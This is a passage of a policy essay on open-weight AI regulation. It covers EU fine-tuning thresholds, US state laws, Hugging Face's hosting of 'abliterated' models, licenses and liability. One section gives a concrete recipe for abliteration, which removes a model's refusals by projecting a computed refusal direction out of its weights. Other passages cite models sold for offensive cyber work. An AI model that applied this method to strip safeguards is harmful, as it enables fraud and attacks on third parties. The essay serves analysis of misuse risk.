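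These duties could lower the marginal risk of the most capable releases, because a provider that tests its model properly may decide to hold it back. They do less after a release. However, the EU's AI Office has had the power since August 2, 2026 to demand access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

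### When someone who fine-tunes becomes a provider

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act does not specify who is responsible for a fine-tuned model, so the Commission addressed the question in guidelines. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's threshold for this is a modification that uses a third of the original training computation. The law firm Freshfields notes that if people can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

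The new provider has to document only its own changes and training data. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model comes close to this threshold. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models on 550 billion tokens, then used about 305 million to restore the missing biology. For the same model, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this fine-tuning took about 0.06% as much computation as the original training, and the threshold is 600 times higher than that. Fine-tuning on one person's mailbox would take far less still.

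The Commission set the threshold high so that people could build on existing models without heavy paperwork. The threshold does very little to prevent misuse, because some of the most harmful changes are among those that need the least compute. The rule might apply to an organization that ran reinforcement learning on a huge scale on someone else's open model, so it might have some effect on hacking. It would not affect a fraudster using a LoRA adapter. The Act's new ban on systems for making sexual images of real people is better targeted, because it depends on what a system is designed to do.

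### State laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. The Paypers described the California and New York laws in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in July.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
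| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law imposes the same duties on developers whether or not they publish a model's weights. It also contains a version of the marginal-risk test. Developers must plan for catastrophic risks, but these do not include a model giving out information that people can find in much the same form without AI.

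Frameworks and audits can show outsiders how a developer evaluated a model before releasing it. Incident reports are less useful for open-weight models, because developers can rarely monitor how they are used. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company could release a powerful model without being covered. These laws also focus on very large harms, so they leave out smaller ones such as a single fraud or a fake nude of a classmate.

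The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the June order doesn't mention the Trump administration's earlier efforts to override state AI laws.

### Hugging Face and models without refusals

Hosts can still remove files after a release. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for Transformer, reported that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning someone had removed their safeguards.

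Abliteration removes refusals without fine-tuning. Somebody runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones and records its internal signals. The difference between the average signals for the two sets, scaled to length one, gives a direction, r. The signal along r largely determines whether the model refuses. The person then replaces each relevant weight matrix W with W − r(rᵀW), which removes the part of its output that lies along r. Andrew Arditi and colleagues published the research behind this method in 2024. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024.

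These figures count files, including several versions of the same base model, and don't measure how many people use the models for crime. But some of the demand is criminal. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found criminals increasingly running malicious services on uncensored models.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't clearly break this rule, because the person who modified it may have had another purpose.

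Stokel-Walker reports that in early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same user stayed up, although people had to accept conditions before downloading it. In Audnai's own tests, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A third version, from a different user, also stayed up. Its makers described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and said it had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

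If the company's decision depended on the label, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing a duller name. The file would work exactly as before.

### The dispute over hosting

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that these models naturally attract criminals. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks that offering everybody a model with the safeguards already removed is different.

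Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the refusal-removal tool Heretic, replies that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". 何 (2026) reports more of the dispute in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, and Woodward agrees that security professionals can use such models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that these benefits outweigh the risks. Arditi would like researchers to look for ways to customize models without removing every safeguard.

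The marginal risk of hosting a stripped model comes from people who would use it but would not strip one themselves. That group is probably small for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone who can run a model of that size can probably also modify it or pay someone who can. The group is larger for models that run on a laptop, because the download saves a beginner the hardest technical step. Removing those files from the most popular site would deter some casual users, though copies would appear elsewhere.

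Hosts have more control when they run a model for their visitors. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that only 3% of the image tools AI Forensics examined on the site had any moderation. Hugging Face could filter requests to these tools much as a closed provider does. This would lower the risk from people who can't run an image model themselves, while leaving researchers free to download the weights.

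### Cloud companies and bans on models

The strongest proposal for hosts is in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, where MacCarthy (2026) argues that the US should ban open models that fail a safety assessment. Critics say a ban would be pointless because people around the world can copy weights within minutes. MacCarthy replies that users still need to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company such as Amazon, and that American law can reach both.

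People don't always need a hosting company to distribute or run an open-weight model. NTIA notes that Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. But large models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, according to NTIA. A ban that cloud companies enforced would therefore do more against hacking with the largest models than against phishing with small ones, which a fraudster might run on a home computer. A hacker who needed a cluster would have to find a foreign or dishonest supplier.

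### Licenses

Some developers publish weights under a license that forbids harmful uses. NTIA says these terms are sometimes "hard to enforce". The developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and go to court, usually after the harm has happened.

Licenses probably have more effect on companies than on fraudsters, because companies have assets and reputations to lose. A license may also give a developer grounds to ask a host to remove a modified copy. That could reduce casual misuse if developers checked for such copies and hosts responded quickly.

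### Fraud and data-protection law

A person who commits fraud with a fine-tuned model breaks the same laws as one who writes scam emails by hand. The law firm Linklaters lists the main American statutes, which cover computer fraud, wire fraud and identity fraud. The June 2026 order directs the Justice Department to prioritize cases in which criminals used AI. More prosecutions could reduce attempts, but mainly where the police can make arrests. Like better email filters, they would also reduce fraud committed without open models.

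Data-protection law applies earlier, to the data used for fine-tuning. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to have a legal basis for using personal data, including to train a model, and to keep it secure. Someone who trains a model on a stolen mailbox is unlikely to comply, so the law matters more for the company that owned the mailbox. If the company deletes old mail and protects the rest, a thief has less to train on or paste into a prompt.

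The regulation also affects honest organizations that want to publish a model fine-tuned on their customers' records. Such a model may have memorized some of those records, and the European Data Protection Board advised in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

### Who is liable for a modified model

Suppose a company publishes a model and a hobbyist modifies it so that it no longer refuses requests. A website hosts the new version, and a fraudster fine-tunes it on stolen mail and uses it to trick someone out of $5,000. The fraudster is liable but may be impossible to find. It is unsettled whether the victim could recover anything from the company, the hobbyist or the website.

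The Commission's one-third threshold determines who has to comply with the AI Act, but not who compensates victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, covers software. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can become liable as its manufacturer. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which might protect the hobbyist. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the stolen $5,000.

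Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, which is close to the marginal-risk question applied to a single victim. If a fraudster used an open-weight model, its developer could argue that the fraudster would otherwise have used another one. That may well be true, since so many similar models are available. The victim could answer that every developer would have the same excuse, as would every asbestos mining company.

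Liability would give developers a reason to test their models more thoroughly and to withhold the most dangerous ones. But a developer that had to pay for all later misuse might stop publishing harmless models too.

### The July 2026 open letter

In summer 2026, some Trump administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models. MacCarthy describes this as retaliation for alleged distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from another company's model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

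On July 24, two dozen companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, responded with an open letter (AI News, 2026). The published text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by August 3. Although OpenAI sells access to closed models and might gain from restrictions on open ones, it signed later, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic was not on the August 3 list.

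The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

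Much of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. These benefits are real, but they don't show that the risks are small. On security, the signatories rely on the history of open-source software, which is a poor guide to harms that patches can't fix.

Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when harm builds up gradually. A government could measure how one release affected phishing losses and adjust its rules before the next. If a model might help someone cause a catastrophe, waiting for demonstrated harm would mean acting too late to prevent it.

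### The case for limits on the most capable releases

MacCarthy agrees with the signatories that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but wants the most capable ones to go through the same review as closed models. For example, MacCarthy sees no sense in letting Meta skip a test just because it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

A review would still be useful even though users can remove the safeguards it approves. Reviewers can first remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy's defense, that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, is weaker.

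MacCarthy also cites a researcher who asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. This shows that the model did not refuse, but not whether the answer was correct or, as with the MIT study of pathogens, whether it gave more than a web search would.

Export controls are a more doubtful way to limit releases. An article in Just Security argues that they would end open access by forcing developers to check who was downloading a model, and would do little about domestic misuse. It recommends judging each model separately.

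A limit would lower marginal risk most if it applied to a model clearly ahead of every open alternative. GLM-5.3 was such a model in hacking, but an American rule could not have stopped its Chinese developer, Z.ai, from publishing it. MacCarthy therefore wants the US to cooperate with China, and to use access to the American market as leverage by making every model sold there pass a review. The two governments were due to start talks on AI safety in September. MacCarthy thinks they can agree on narrow, technical issues where they share an interest, as they already do in working together against online scam centers.
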